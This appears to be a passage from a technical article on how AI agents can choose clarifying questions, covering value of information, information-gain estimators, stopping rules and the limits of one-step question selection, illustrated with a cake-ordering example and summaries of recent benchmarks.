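A question's value depends on the losses, so the same question can be worthless for one decision and valuable for another. "Does anyone have dietary restrictions?" was worth nothing to an agent that scored 1 for guessing the goal and 0 otherwise. Under the cake's losses it is worth 3.05, because a "no" makes an ordinary cake the better order. The statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that one source of information is at least as valuable as a second for every decision only if the second is equivalent to a noisier version of the first. A forgetful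 host's answers are a noisier version of a reliable host's, so the reliable host is at least as useful for every decision. Neither the flavour question nor the allergy question is a noisier version of the other, so no ranking of the two can be right for all losses.

### When to stop asking

Subtracting each question's cost from its value also gives the agent a rule for when to stop asking. The agent asks the question with the largest difference, and acts when no difference is positive. Health economists use the same method to decide whether to fund research. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* subtracts the cost of a proposed study from the expected benefit of the better decision its data would allow.

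Information gain alone doesn't tell an agent when to stop asking. Suppose the forgetful host has an independent 80% chance of remembering an allergy each time the agent asks. Asking about allergies is worth 2.5 the first time, 1.74 after one "no", and 0.35 after two. With a penalty of 1 per question, the agent stops after two "no" answers and orders an ordinary cake. A third question would still gain 0.03 bits, and the gain from the next question stays positive however often the host says "no".

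*Value of Information: Sensitivity Analysis and Research Design in Bayesian Evidence Synthesis* points out that benefits and costs must be on the same scale, and suggests that decision-makers state how much they would pay for a given reduction in variance. A designer could similarly assign a value to each bit, but no single value gives the right result for the cake. A bit must be worth more than 2.13 to justify the allergy question at a cost of 1, but no more than 0.5 to rule out the flavour question.

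Another option is to set a threshold for asking. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) has a language model rate how incomplete a request is, from 0 to 1, and the agent asks for clarification whenever the rating reaches a fixed level. This rule does not account for the stakes. Suppose an agent stops asking once it is 90% sure of the goal. After the user answers "lemon", it is 90% sure that they want an ordinary lemon cake. If it orders that cake, its expected loss is 10, almost twice what it would have been if the agent had asked nothing.

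An agent can also check whether thinking of more questions is worthwhile. The value of *perfect information* is the value of learning the whole goal, and no question can be worth more. In the cake example, it is 5.25 at the start and 0.75 once the agent knows about the allergy. Since 0.75 is less than the cost of a question, the agent can stop without considering more questions. *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information* uses this test for medical trials, which can stop if even perfect information would not justify continuing. The test also suits conversation, where nobody can list every possible question.

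### What can be said for information gain

Information gain needs only probabilities, but this comparison also needs the losses of 1, 5 and 100, which nobody gave the agent and a real user would struggle to supply. Rough numbers are enough when one mistake is as much worse than the others as it is here. With the other losses fixed, the allergy question is worth more than the flavour question as long as serving nuts to an allergic guest is more than 7.5 times as bad as serving the wrong flavour. The answer also depends on the drawbacks of the safe choice. If nut-free cakes were as cheap and as good as ordinary ones, the agent could always order one, and the allergy question would be worth nothing. Importance scores, covered in a later section, are a rough substitute for such judgements.

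The agent may also face decisions that the calculation leaves out. Knowing the user's favourite flavour saves 0.75 on each order, so if the user will order two cakes and their taste won't change, the flavour question is worth 1.5, which is enough to justify asking it. An assistant that serves someone for years can't list all the decisions it will make. Information gain is a more reasonable choice for such an assistant, because it equals the value of information when the agent must choose which belief to report and receives a logarithmic score for the report.

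Sometimes no single answer would change the agent's action, but two answers together would. Suppose the bakery also sells an ice-cream cake. If the venue has a freezer and the party is indoors, this cake is 10 better than the agent's best alternative. Otherwise it is 12 worse. Each condition has an independent probability of 50%. If the agent learns only that there is a freezer, the ice-cream cake still has an expected result of −1, so the agent doesn't order it. The same is true if it learns only that the party is indoors. Each question has an information gain of 1 bit but is worth zero on its own, so an agent that evaluates one question at a time asks neither. Together the questions are worth 2.5, because a quarter of the time the agent gains 10 by ordering the ice-cream cake. If it asks about the party only after hearing that there is a freezer, it asks 1.5 questions on average and, with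 1 subtracted per question, comes out 1 ahead.

This last problem arises when an agent looks only one question ahead. An agent that evaluates whole sequences of questions avoids it, but must do a much larger calculation.

### Learning the value of a question from forum posts

Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, trained neural networks to rank questions by expected value several years before designers could have a language model simulate a user. Their data came from three StackExchange forums about computers, where people often ask for missing details before they offer help. In their example, someone wants help with a setting in the Ubuntu operating system. "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" is a good question because the answer is probably useful. Asking for the make of the wifi card is worse because the answer is probably irrelevant. Asking whether the person runs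 a particular version on a particular kind of processor is too specific, since the helper would learn little from a "no".

For each post, the system finds the ten most similar posts in the collection, including the post itself. The questions readers asked about these posts are the candidate questions, and the posters' replies are the possible answers. One network estimates how probable each answer is, and another estimates how useful the post would be with that answer added. To score a question, the system multiplies the two estimates for each answer and adds up the results. It doesn't subtract the usefulness of the original post, which is the same for every question and so doesn't affect the ranking.

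Rao and Daumé collected 77,097 posts, each with a question and an answer. They trained the usefulness network to give a high score to the question-and-answer pair that followed a post, and low scores to pairs from similar posts. Usefulness here means how closely a pair resembles what people asked and answered, because the data don't record whether anyone solved the problem.

Ten experts then judged the candidate questions for 500 posts, two to a post. They seldom agreed on the best question, but one expert's favourite was usually acceptable to the other. The system's top choice was the favourite of at least one expert in 27.7% of cases, compared with 25.2% for a network with the same inputs but no value calculation, and 17.5% for random choice. When Rao and Daumé removed the question that a reader had actually asked, the neural networks no longer differed significantly, so the benefit of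 the value calculation itself is uncertain. The system also has no penalty for each question asked and no rule for when to stop.

### Value minus cost with a language model

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, added both to a method that needs no training. At each turn, the agent goes through these steps:

1. A language model states a probability for each possible goal.
2. The model writes a few yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions.
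3. It predicts how a user with each goal would answer, which gives the probability of each answer.
4. It adds each imagined answer to the conversation and states its probabilities for the goals again.
5. The agent computes the value of each question minus its cost. It asks the best one if the result is positive, and otherwise acts.

Dong and colleagues tested their method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in four domains. The agent guessed which of 100 animals a player had in mind, diagnosed one of 15 medical conditions, chose a flight for someone whose earlier choices it had seen, and shopped online from a request with details removed. A correct animal earned 1 point and a correct diagnosis earned 10. They compared the method with asking nothing, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model decide when to stop, and stopping once the model's stated confidence passed a threshold.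 For the fixed number and the threshold, they tried several settings and used the best for the comparison.

By their count, the method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, but some of the results counted as matches were slightly lower scores. For example, with GPT-4.1 and a cost of 0.01 per question, the method scored 14.14 on the two guessing games together, while asking as many questions as the rules allowed scored 14.40. The largest gain came with Gemini at a cost of 0.05, where the method scored 5.01 against 3.65.

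One pair of conversations shows how the stakes affect when an agent stops asking. In the medical conversation, an agent with a 90% confidence threshold stopped after nine questions with the wrong diagnosis, irritable bowel syndrome. An agent using the value calculation asked thirteen questions and by then had changed its diagnosis to constipation. In the animal game, where less was at stake, the agent using the value calculation stopped after eight questions, when it was only 55% confident but had already guessed the right animal. The threshold agent asked seventeen questions.

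The method did worse when the penalty for each question was high. At a penalty of 0.20, Gemini scored −0.96, while asking nothing would have scored 0. With correct probabilities, an agent that asks only when a question's value exceeds the penalty can't expect to do worse than one that never asks. The model must therefore have overestimated what it would learn. Dong and colleagues found its probabilities less reliable for diagnoses than for animals, and the diagnoses carried the higher reward.

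The method is called "parameter-free" because it has no threshold to tune, but someone still has to set the reward for each outcome and the penalty for asking a question on the same scale. Here the experimenters set both, and they assumed the same penalty for every question, though a tenth question probably annoys people more than the first.

These experiments provide more evidence about when to stop asking than about which question to ask. None of the alternatives chose questions by expected information gain. In the two guessing games, every wrong guess within a game is equally bad, so choosing by value and choosing by information gain should often lead to similar questions. The medical prompt even included an instruction to write questions that roughly halve the list of conditions. A direct test would need a task in which some missing facts matter far more than others.

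### Do agents ask about the facts that matter?

Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) built such a task in *From Questions to Decisions*. Their benchmark, Ask2Decide, contains 43 planning problems in areas such as routing, scheduling and staffing. The agent receives a request and incomplete records. An operator, played by a person or a language model, knows facts missing from both, such as that one vehicle must return to the depot by 10:00. The operator answers only questions about specific objects, so asking "Any other constraints?" gets no information.

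An optimisation program scores each plan against the true facts. A plan that can't be carried out has a loss of 1, and any other plan has a loss equal to the fraction by which it falls short of the best one, up to 1. The program also computes how much it matters not to know a fact. If ℓ₁(a) is the loss of plan a when the fact holds and ℓ₀(a) is its loss when the fact doesn't hold, the *regret* is

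Δ = min_a max{ℓ₁(a), ℓ₀(a)}

The regret of not knowing a fact is the worst loss that the safest plan can suffer. If one plan is best whatever the fact turns out to be, the regret is zero and the agent has no reason to ask. Unlike the value of information, regret doesn't depend on how probable the fact is. On the scale of losses used for the cake, not knowing about the allergy has a regret of 5, because a nut-free cake loses at most 5, and not knowing the flavour has a regret of 1.

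A fact may not be worth asking about if it lowers the achievable profit but leaves the best decision unchanged. In a task about blending sweets, learning the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best achievable profit from $3,250 to $2,800. The best blend stays the same, so the regret from not knowing the price is zero. The price of maltose changes the best blend, and the regret from not knowing it is 0.093.

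Regret also depends on what else the agent knows. In a task about door-to-door rides, the 10:00 return has a regret of 0.353 for an agent that has only the records, but 0.007 for an agent that knows all the other hidden facts. By contrast, a 25-minute limit on each ride has a regret of zero for the agent with only the records and 0.141 for the agent that knows the rest. Like the freezer, the limit matters only in combination with other facts, so an agent that valued each question separately at the start would not ask about it.

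For comparison, Tang, Fan and colleagues added "twins", which are facts of the same form about a different object that don't change the best plan. Asking when either vehicle will return would remove uncertainty, but only the first vehicle's return time changes the plan. The agent has to reason about its plan to tell the two questions apart.

They tested four models: GLM-5.3 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. When the models knew every fact from the start, 5–28% of their first plans couldn't be carried out. When they had to ask, the figure was 58–98%. GLM-5.3 Flash asked fewer than one question per task. The other three learned the relevant facts only slightly more often than the twins, and on the 17 larger tasks with exactly computed regret, not even that:

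| Model | Relevant facts learned | Twins learned | Relevant facts, larger tasks | Twins, larger tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 52% | 41% | 37% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 39% | 32% | 31% | 33% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43% | 38% | 26% | 27% |

The small overall preference is uncertain because each model attempted each task only once and the 95% intervals for the two kinds of fact overlap for all three models. GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 11.2 questions on the larger tasks, so the models were not simply asking too few.

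These models chose questions by their own judgement, so the benchmark doesn't compare value with information gain, but it does show how the two could differ. If the hidden goal θ includes every fact about the day, learning an irrelevant twin can yield as many bits as learning a relevant fact. A designer could instead define θ as the best plan. Learning a fact with no bearing on the plan would then yield no information, but a fact that changes the plan slightly could still yield as much as one that ruins it. Tang, Fan and colleagues suggest having an agent rank its questions by regret, but they haven't tested this yet.

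Nineteen participants also played the operator in 79 sessions, sending 321 replies to an agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies rejected it or gave a hint without stating the fact that would correct it. A language model given a simple prompt to play the operator left the fact out in only 7% of such replies. A benchmark with this kind of simulated user can make questions look less necessary than they are, since the agent can submit a poor plan and wait for the correction. The effect on the final plans was small here. Their average loss was 0.117 with people and 0.085 with the simulated user, a gap that could be due to the uncertainty in the two figures. The participants weren't experts in the tasks and worked from written notes, so a real dispatcher might reply differently.

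### When in a task to ask

The value of a question also falls as the agent commits itself. The formula for V(h) takes the best of the actions still available, and an agent has fewer to choose from once it has bought an ordinary cake it can't return. The answer about the allergy still provides 0.469 bits, but it can no longer change the order.

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured this decline in long tasks. They took 84 task descriptions, each missing a detail, from benchmarks for using software tools, office work and repairing code. The agents couldn't ask questions. Instead, the experimenters inserted the missing detail as a message from the user after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the steps the agent needed with full instructions.

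On the software-tool tasks, the timing mattered most when the missing detail was the goal, such as what the agent should produce. The table gives the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded, for missing goals and for missing inputs, such as which data to use:

| When the detail arrived | Missing goal | Missing input |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| After 10% | 0.78 | 0.46 |
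| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

A missing goal affects almost every step, so an agent that guesses wrong soon has little work worth keeping. A missing input affects fewer steps, and the agent can sometimes find it by exploring. The steep drop for goals comes from only 18 combinations of task and model, and the other benchmarks don't reproduce it. On the office tasks, success was so rare that timing made no clear difference. On the code repairs, agents succeeded 71% of the time when they learned the goal after 90% of the steps, and 46% when they never learned it. The abstract's claim that any detail arriving after the midpoint is worse than none is therefore too strong.

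In a separate test, Gulati and colleagues let three models from 2025 ask questions whenever they liked. Each model made 100 runs across seven office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its runs, with its first question coming on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Judging by the timings from the software-tool tasks, questions about the goal came too late to help much. Claude asked less often than GPT-5.2 but succeeded in more of its runs, 11% against 3%, possibly because it asked better questions or was better at the work.

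## Why the best next question cannot be computed exactly

The cake example is small enough to work out by hand, with eight goals, three questions and at most four answers to each, but open-ended conversation has no such limits. Hahn and colleagues write that choosing the action with the largest information gain "can be computationally challenging", but they move on to substitutes without explaining why it is challenging. Choosing just the next question is already difficult, and planning several adds to the difficulty. Part of the difficulty is a statistical problem that researchers have largely solved, and the rest comes from working with language.

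### The number of possible goals

If a request leaves 20 details open and each has five possible values, there are 5²⁰, or about 9.5 × 10¹³, possible goals. Both formulas for expected information gain sum over every goal, so a program that handled a million goals per second would need about three years to evaluate one question.

If the details are independent, the agent can avoid most of this work. It needs only 100 probabilities, five for each detail, and a question about the flavour uses only five of them. Hahn and colleagues assume independence when they measure how well an agent's belief fits the picture the user has in mind. But real details are often related, and an answer can link details that were independent before. In the cake example, suppose the agent asks whether the user wants an ordinary cake that is chocolate or vanilla, and the user says no. If the user wants chocolate, the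 cake must now be nut-free, but a lemon cake still has a 90% chance of being ordinary.

Sampling works whether or not the details are independent. In *Monte Carlo* estimation, a program draws N goals at random from the agent's belief and averages over them. The typical error of an ordinary average shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, regardless of how many possible goals there are. But a sample can miss rare goals. If an allergy has a probability of 1%, a sample of 100 goals has a 37% chance of not including it.

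### An average inside a logarithm

Unfortunately, expected information gain is not an ordinary average. It is the average, over pairs of goal and answer, of

log₂ [ p(y | θ, q) / p(y | h, q) ]

The answer model supplies the numerator. The denominator is the probability of the answer when the agent doesn't know the goal:

p(y | h, q) = Σ p(θ | h) p(y | θ, q)

This is itself an average over all the goals, and it sits inside the logarithm. *Nested Monte Carlo* estimates it with a second round of sampling:

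1. Draw a goal θₙ from the agent's belief.
2. Draw an answer yₙ that a user with this goal might give.
3. Draw M fresh goals θₙₘ, and average the probabilities that users with these goals would give the answer yₙ.
4. Divide p(yₙ | θₙ, q) by that average and take the logarithm.
5. Repeat the steps N times and average the results.

In symbols,

EIG(q) ≈ (1/N) Σₙ log₂ [ p(yₙ | θₙ, q) / ( (1/M) Σₘ p(yₙ | θₙₘ, q) ) ]

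The estimate is biased upwards. The average in step 3 is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and these errors would cancel out if the program used the average directly. But the program takes the logarithm of the average, and the logarithm is steeper for small numbers, so an underestimate changes the result more than an equally large overestimate does. The logarithm of the denominator is therefore too low on average, which makes the estimated gain too high.

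The earlier question "Does anyone have dietary restrictions?" has a true gain of 0.211 bits. The estimate averages 0.456 bits with one fresh goal in step 3, 0.239 with ten, and 0.214 with 100. Increasing N makes the estimate steadier but leaves these averages unchanged. The bias also differs between questions, so it can change their ranking. "Will it be a fun party?" has no bias, because its answers have the same probabilities under every goal.

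Reliable answers can cause a worse failure. Suppose the simulated user answers "lemon" to the flavour question. There is a 5.6% chance that none of ten fresh goals is a lemon cake, in which case the average in step 3 is zero and the estimated gain is infinite.

*On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues, 2017) derives how fast the error shrinks. For smooth problems, which exclude cases like the lemon one, the mean squared error is of the order of 1/N + 1/M², where the first term comes from random variation and the second from bias. The total number of samples is T = N × M. As T grows, the error shrinks fastest if N increases in proportion to M². The typical error then shrinks as T^(−1/3), compared with T^(−1/2) for an ordinary average, so cutting it to a tenth takes 1,000 times as many samples instead of 100 times as many.

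In a test problem with a known answer, holding M fixed made the estimate settle on a wrong value, as the theory predicts. But the long-run rule was a poor guide for small budgets. Under that rule, 1,000 samples would be split into about 100 repetitions with ten fresh goals each, but about 32 repetitions with 32 goals each worked best.

If a question has only a few possible answers, the program doesn't need a second round of sampling. It draws N goals once and uses them to estimate the probability of every answer:

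p̂(y) = (1/N) Σₙ p(y | θₙ, q)

The estimated gain is the entropy of p̂(y) minus the average entropy of the answer for each sampled goal. Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues proved that the typical error of this estimate shrinks as N^(−1/2), the same rate as for an ordinary average. The estimate is also biased slightly downward, but this bias shrinks faster than the random error. For the question about dietary restrictions, the estimate averages 0.184 bits with ten sampled goals and 0.208 bits with 100. Choudhury and colleagues use this estimator in an agent that asks only multiple-choice questions.

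### How statisticians avoid the nested average

Many experiments have too many possible results to list, for example when the result is a measurement. Nested Monte Carlo then estimates the denominator from scratch for each simulated result, even though similar results have similar probabilities. The methods in *Variational Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design* (2019) use this similarity. One of them trains a function r(y) to approximate p(y | h, q) and uses it for every simulated result. If the training takes M samples, the total computation is proportional to N + M instead of N × M.

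An imperfect r(y) overestimates the gain on average, so the method gives an upper bound. In the cake example, the agent expects a "yes" to the allergy question with probability 0.1. If r(y) instead gives "yes" a probability of 0.2, the bound is 0.522 bits, compared with a true gain of 0.469 bits. Training adjusts r(y) to minimize the bound.

Another method approximates the belief after each answer and gives a lower bound. Suppose the approximate probability of an allergy is 90% after a "yes" and 5% after a "no", but the correct values are 100% and zero. The lower bound is then 0.387 bits, so the true gain must lie between that and the upper bound of 0.522 bits. These bounds can be enough to rank questions, because a question is certainly better than another if its lower bound is above the other's upper bound. In practice, a program estimates the bounds from samples, so they also have some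 random error.

These *variational* methods recover the T^(−1/2) rate if the functions they can learn include the correct one. Otherwise the estimate settles on a wrong value, however long the program runs. To avoid this, one of the four estimators in the 2019 paper uses its learned approximation only to guide nested sampling. Its estimate approaches the true gain, but in the long run at the slower T^(−1/3) rate.

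The paper compared the estimators on the economics problem of learning a buyer's preferences by offering prices and observing the responses. With the same amount of computation, the best variational estimator had about a fiftieth of the mean squared error of nested Monte Carlo.

In their review, Rainforth and colleagues describe a 2022 method that removes the bias. A rough nested estimate would average out to the true gain if the program added the correction from doubling the number of fresh goals, the correction from doubling it again, and so on forever. The program can't compute this infinite sum, so it picks one of the terms at random, choosing terms that take more computation less often, and divides it by the probability of picking it. The result equals the true gain on average, and for most problems the error from averaging many draws shrinks at the T^(−1/2) rate.

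The nested average is manageable for an experimenter with a fixed statistical model, but these tools are harder to use in conversation. In *Design Amortization for Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design*, Kennamer, Walton and Ihler (2022) point out that earlier variational methods trained a new approximation for every design considered, and they instead train one network that can evaluate many designs. An agent would need a network that also works for questions and conversations that didn't exist when it was trained.

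### Searching for the best question

To find the best question, an agent has to compare the possible questions, so an accurate estimate for one isn't enough. One study in the 2019 paper, on how people respond to stylised faces, has only 36 possible designs, and a program can evaluate all of them. But if a question has ten words and each comes from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10⁴⁰ possible strings, which is too many to evaluate, and nearly all of them are nonsense.

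When the choice is a number, such as a dose or a price, a program can follow the gradient, which means repeatedly calculating and making small changes that increase the information gain. A question can't be adjusted gradually in this way. Replacing "nut" with "pollen" in the allergy question reduces its gain from 0.469 bits to zero, if pollen allergies are unrelated to the order, and there is no question halfway between the two. Rainforth and colleagues mention methods that replace discrete choices with continuous ones, but say that the problem needs further work.

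Choudhury and colleagues conclude that optimising over all possible questions is not feasible. Like most designers of such systems, they have a language model write a list of candidate questions and choose from those. The agent can't ask about an allergy if the list has no question about one, however accurate its estimates are. A longer list is less likely to leave out a good question, but it takes more work to evaluate. It also requires more accurate estimates, because the candidate with the highest estimate may rank first only because its value was overestimated.

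The agent can at least check how much a better list of questions could help. A question with k possible answers provides at most log₂ k bits, so a yes-or-no question that provides 0.95 bits is close to the maximum of 1. The flavour question provides 2 bits, the maximum for four answers.

If a question can take any form, the search can return an unhelpful one, such as "Please describe exactly the cake you need." A full answer gains all 2.469 bits, and no narrower question can gain more. An agent will avoid such questions only if its answer model predicts that people will answer them incompletely, or if it penalizes questions that take more effort to answer.

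### One meaning, many wordings

A language model assigns a probability to every string of words, so a program can calculate the entropy of a free-text reply, but the result includes uncertainty about the wording. Someone who wants a lemon cake might write "lemon", "Lemon, please", "the lemon one" or "something lemony". If these four replies are equally likely, the reply has 2 bits of entropy even when the agent already knows the flavour.

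In an exact calculation, differences in wording would cancel out. If each of four flavours can be worded in four ways, the answer entropy is 4 bits. Knowing the goal would leave 2 of those bits, so the flavour question still gains 2 bits. But people can phrase a reply in far more than four ways, so the agent can't list every possible answer and has to estimate both entropies. The information gain is then a small difference between two large, uncertain estimates.

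Descriptions of the goal cause a similar problem. After reading "something lemony", a language model may start to describe possible goals in the user's own words. Its uncertainty about the wording falls, and a program that measures entropy over these descriptions counts the drop as information about the goal.

Choudhury and colleagues point out that the two formulas for expected information gain agree only if they use the same joint probabilities of goals and answers. But a language model's joint probabilities depend on whether it generates the goal or the answer first. The formulas can therefore give different gains for the same question, and the model alone doesn't determine which is right.

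They also argue that the entropy of a model's predictions over complex text is usually not a sensible measure of uncertainty. Their agent therefore measures uncertainty over multiple-choice answers, which are simpler than the goals. They tested this decision in games of 20 Questions with six language models and three categories of hidden item. A version that instead measured uncertainty over the items had a lower success rate in all 18 combinations of model and category.

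*Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) proposes calculating entropy over meanings. A program samples several texts, groups those that imply each other, adds up the probabilities within each group, and calculates the entropy over the groups. The four replies about lemon cake would form one group, so the entropy would be zero. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) explains that a model that predicts whether one text follows from another can do the grouping. If a general language model makes these judgements, they are partly random. *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) allows for this randomness by using spectral clustering, an established method for finding groups, and proves that its measure converges under a weak assumption about the model.

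*A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (Abbasian, Farahani and colleagues, 2026) shows how far the two kinds of entropy can differ. The researchers gave language models the same health query 500 times and compared the diagnoses. In one case of heart disease, Mistral Large worded the diagnosis three ways, which gave an entropy of 1.145 bits. All three belonged to the same clinical category, so the entropy over categories was zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had received less information about the patient, gave 17 different diagnoses with an entropy of 2.703 bits. Grouping them by category reduced the entropy to 0.930 bits, so this model varied in its conclusions as well as its wording.

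The result depends on how broad the groups are. A clinical category can contain diagnoses that need different treatment, and "lemon cake" can cover two products at the same bakery. The agent misses questions worth asking if its groups are too broad, and asks about differences that don't matter if they are too narrow.

### When an exact calculation is easy

Abbasian and colleagues also built a system that calculates information gain exactly. It questions a patient before passing the query to a chatbot, using a knowledge graph that records which symptoms go with which diagnoses. The graph contains 129,815 diagnoses, but the system keeps at most eight that fit the symptoms the patient has mentioned, and gives each the same probability. It then calculates the gain from asking about each remaining symptom linked to those diagnoses and asks about the one with the highest gain. A language model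 writes the question but can't change which symptom it is about.

A "yes" removes every diagnosis without a link to the symptom, and a "no" removes every diagnosis with one. The diagnosis fully determines the answer, so expected information gain equals answer entropy, and the program only has to count:

| Diagnoses linked to the symptom, out of eight | Expected information gain (bits) |
|---|---|
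| 0 or 8 | 0 |
| 1 or 7 | 0.544 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.811 |
| 3 or 5 | 0.954 |
| 4 | 1 |

The system stops when one diagnosis remains, when no question has a positive gain, or after five questions. In a test with 1,034 synthetic patients, five language models ranked the correct diagnosis first in 57.7–71.1% of cases with the system's help, and in at most 11.0% when they answered without asking anything. This is strong evidence that obtaining the missing symptoms helps, but it doesn't show whether the rule for choosing questions does, because neither comparison method asked any. The 11.0% is also a weak baseline, since a program that always answered "viral sinusitis" would have been right 29% of the time.

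The calculation is exact only for the system's starting belief. Starting with equal probabilities ignores how common each illness is, and viral sinusitis alone accounted for 300 of the test cases. The simulated patients always answered correctly, but one wrong answer from a real patient can permanently eliminate the right diagnosis. If the graph lacks a link between a symptom and an illness, the system may never consider that illness or ask the question that would reveal it.

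## Choosing one question at a time or planning several

Expected information gain measures only the information expected from the next answer, so choosing questions by it can lead to a poor conversation even when the score is exact. *One-step choice* means picking the question with the best score each time, without planning later ones. Computer scientists also call it greedy or myopic.

### Two answers that are useful only together

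Suppose an agent has to find out whether Ann and Bob are in the same city, so that it can book either a meeting room or a video call. Each is equally likely to be in London or Paris, independently of the other, so the agent starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about whether they are together. If Ann says she is in London, Bob is still equally likely to be in either city, so the chance that they are together is still 50%. Asking either person alone therefore gains 0 bits, while asking both gains 1 bit.

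The agent can also ask a colleague whether Ann and Bob are in the same city, and the colleague is right 80% of the time. The answer would reduce the agent's uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.722 bits, a gain of 0.278 bits, so an agent using one-step choice asks the colleague first. If it may ask only two questions, it can then no longer ask both Ann and Bob, and hearing from just one of them won't change its belief.

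| First question | Second question | Gain from the first (bits) | Total gain (bits) | Chance of booking correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague | Ann or Bob | 0.278 | 0.278 | 80% |
| Ann | Bob | 0 | 1 | 100% |

Without the colleague, every question scores zero. An agent that stops when no question has a positive gain would then ask nothing.

Answers have diminishing returns if they are independent once the goal is fixed (see the second section). Here they aren't independent, because if the agent knows that Ann and Bob are in the same city, Ann's answer also reveals Bob's.

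The agent could avoid this problem by defining θ as the pair of cities. Asking Ann would then gain 1 bit, and an agent choosing one question at a time would ask both people. But with a broader θ, the agent can waste questions on facts it doesn't need, such as the colour of the candles.

### Why the best plan is hard to find

A plan for a whole conversation is a tree. It starts with one question and has a branch for each answer, which leads to the next question. The best tree is the one that takes the fewest questions on average to identify the goal.

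Hyafil and Rivest's *Constructing Optimal Binary Decision Trees is NP-Complete* (1976) showed that this problem is one of the NP-complete problems, a large family of equally difficult ones. A proposed solution to any of them is easy to check, but nobody knows a method that always finds one in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. An efficient method for one would give an efficient method for all of them. Whether one exists is the P versus NP question, which was still open in December 2026. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) advises readers not to expect AI to settle it soon.

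The difficulty comes from having a limited list of questions. If the agent may ask any yes-or-no question about the goal, Huffman coding, a standard data compression method, quickly builds the best tree, which averages 2.525 questions for the cake. With a fixed list, even a good approximation is hard to guarantee. When n goals have unequal probabilities, it is NP-hard to guarantee an average within a factor of the best that grows more slowly than log n.

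### How close one-step choice comes

One-step choice achieves this limit when answers are reliable. Dasgupta (2004), in *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy*, proved that it is approximately as good as any other strategy. The strongest bound that Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, cite is

C(one-step) ≤ (ln(1/p_min) + 1) × C(best)

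C is the average number of questions and p_min is the probability of the least likely goal. With n equally likely goals, the factor is ln n + 1. The least likely cakes each have a probability of 0.025, so one-step choice needs at most 4.7 times as many questions as the best plan. It actually needs an average of 3 questions, compared with 2.525 for the best plan, or about 1.2 times as many.

*Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) derives such guarantees from a form of diminishing returns. A score is *adaptively submodular* if a question's expected benefit never rises as the agent hears more answers. When answers are reliable, one such score is volume removal, the total prior probability of the goals ruled out. For yes-or-no questions, expected volume removal and information gain are both highest for the question that splits the remaining probability most evenly.

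The allergy question scores 0.18 at the start of the cake conversation. The goals that remain after the user names a flavour had a total prior probability of 0.25, and the question then scores only 0.045.

A rough argument for the guarantee starts by supposing that the best plan needs c questions on average. Since no question becomes more useful later, at least one must already be expected to reduce the remaining work by a fraction of at least 1/c. If the agent always asks the question with the largest expected reduction, the work shrinks by at least that fraction each time. After about c × ln(1/p_min) questions, the remaining work is less than it would take to rule out even the least likely goal, so the agent has finished. The argument fails for Ann and Bob because the gain from asking Bob rises from 0 bits to 1 bit once Ann has answered.

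*A Tight Analysis of Greedy Yields Subexponential Time Approximation for Uniform Decision Tree* (Li, Liang and Mussmann, 2019) proves that, when all goals are equally likely, one-step choice is worse than the best plan by a factor of at most the order of log n / log C(best). This bound improves as the best plan gets longer. If even the best plan has to work through a sizeable share of the goals one by one, one-step choice is only a constant factor worse.

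### A conclusion that relied on a refuted hypothesis

Li, Liang and Mussmann also drew a conclusion from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which AI systems refuted in October 2026. Under the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some constant c above zero. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula built from three-part clauses. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) and a paper from OpenAI each give a faster algorithm.

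Li, Liang and Mussmann concluded that, when the n goals are equally likely, it is not NP-hard to approximate the best question tree to within a factor that grows with n, however slowly. Their algorithm does this in 2^(n^o(1)) steps, where the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. If the task were NP-hard, 3-SAT would also have an algorithm that fast, which is widely believed to be impossible.

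Their argument therefore needs only the weaker assumption that 3-SAT has no 2^(n^o(1)) algorithm, which is how a footnote in their paper defines the hypothesis. OpenAI's algorithm takes roughly 2^(n log log n / √log n) steps, which isn't close to 2^(n^o(1)), according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The conclusion still holds under the weaker assumption, which nobody has refuted. The guarantees for one-step choice don't depend on either version of the hypothesis.

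### When one-step choice does badly

The guarantee can fail when answers are unreliable. Golovin, Krause and Ray address this by using a larger set of hypotheses, each of which pairs a goal with one way the answers might go wrong, so that an unreliable answer about the goal can be treated as a reliable answer about these pairs. The agent only needs to identify the goal, so they group hypotheses that share one.

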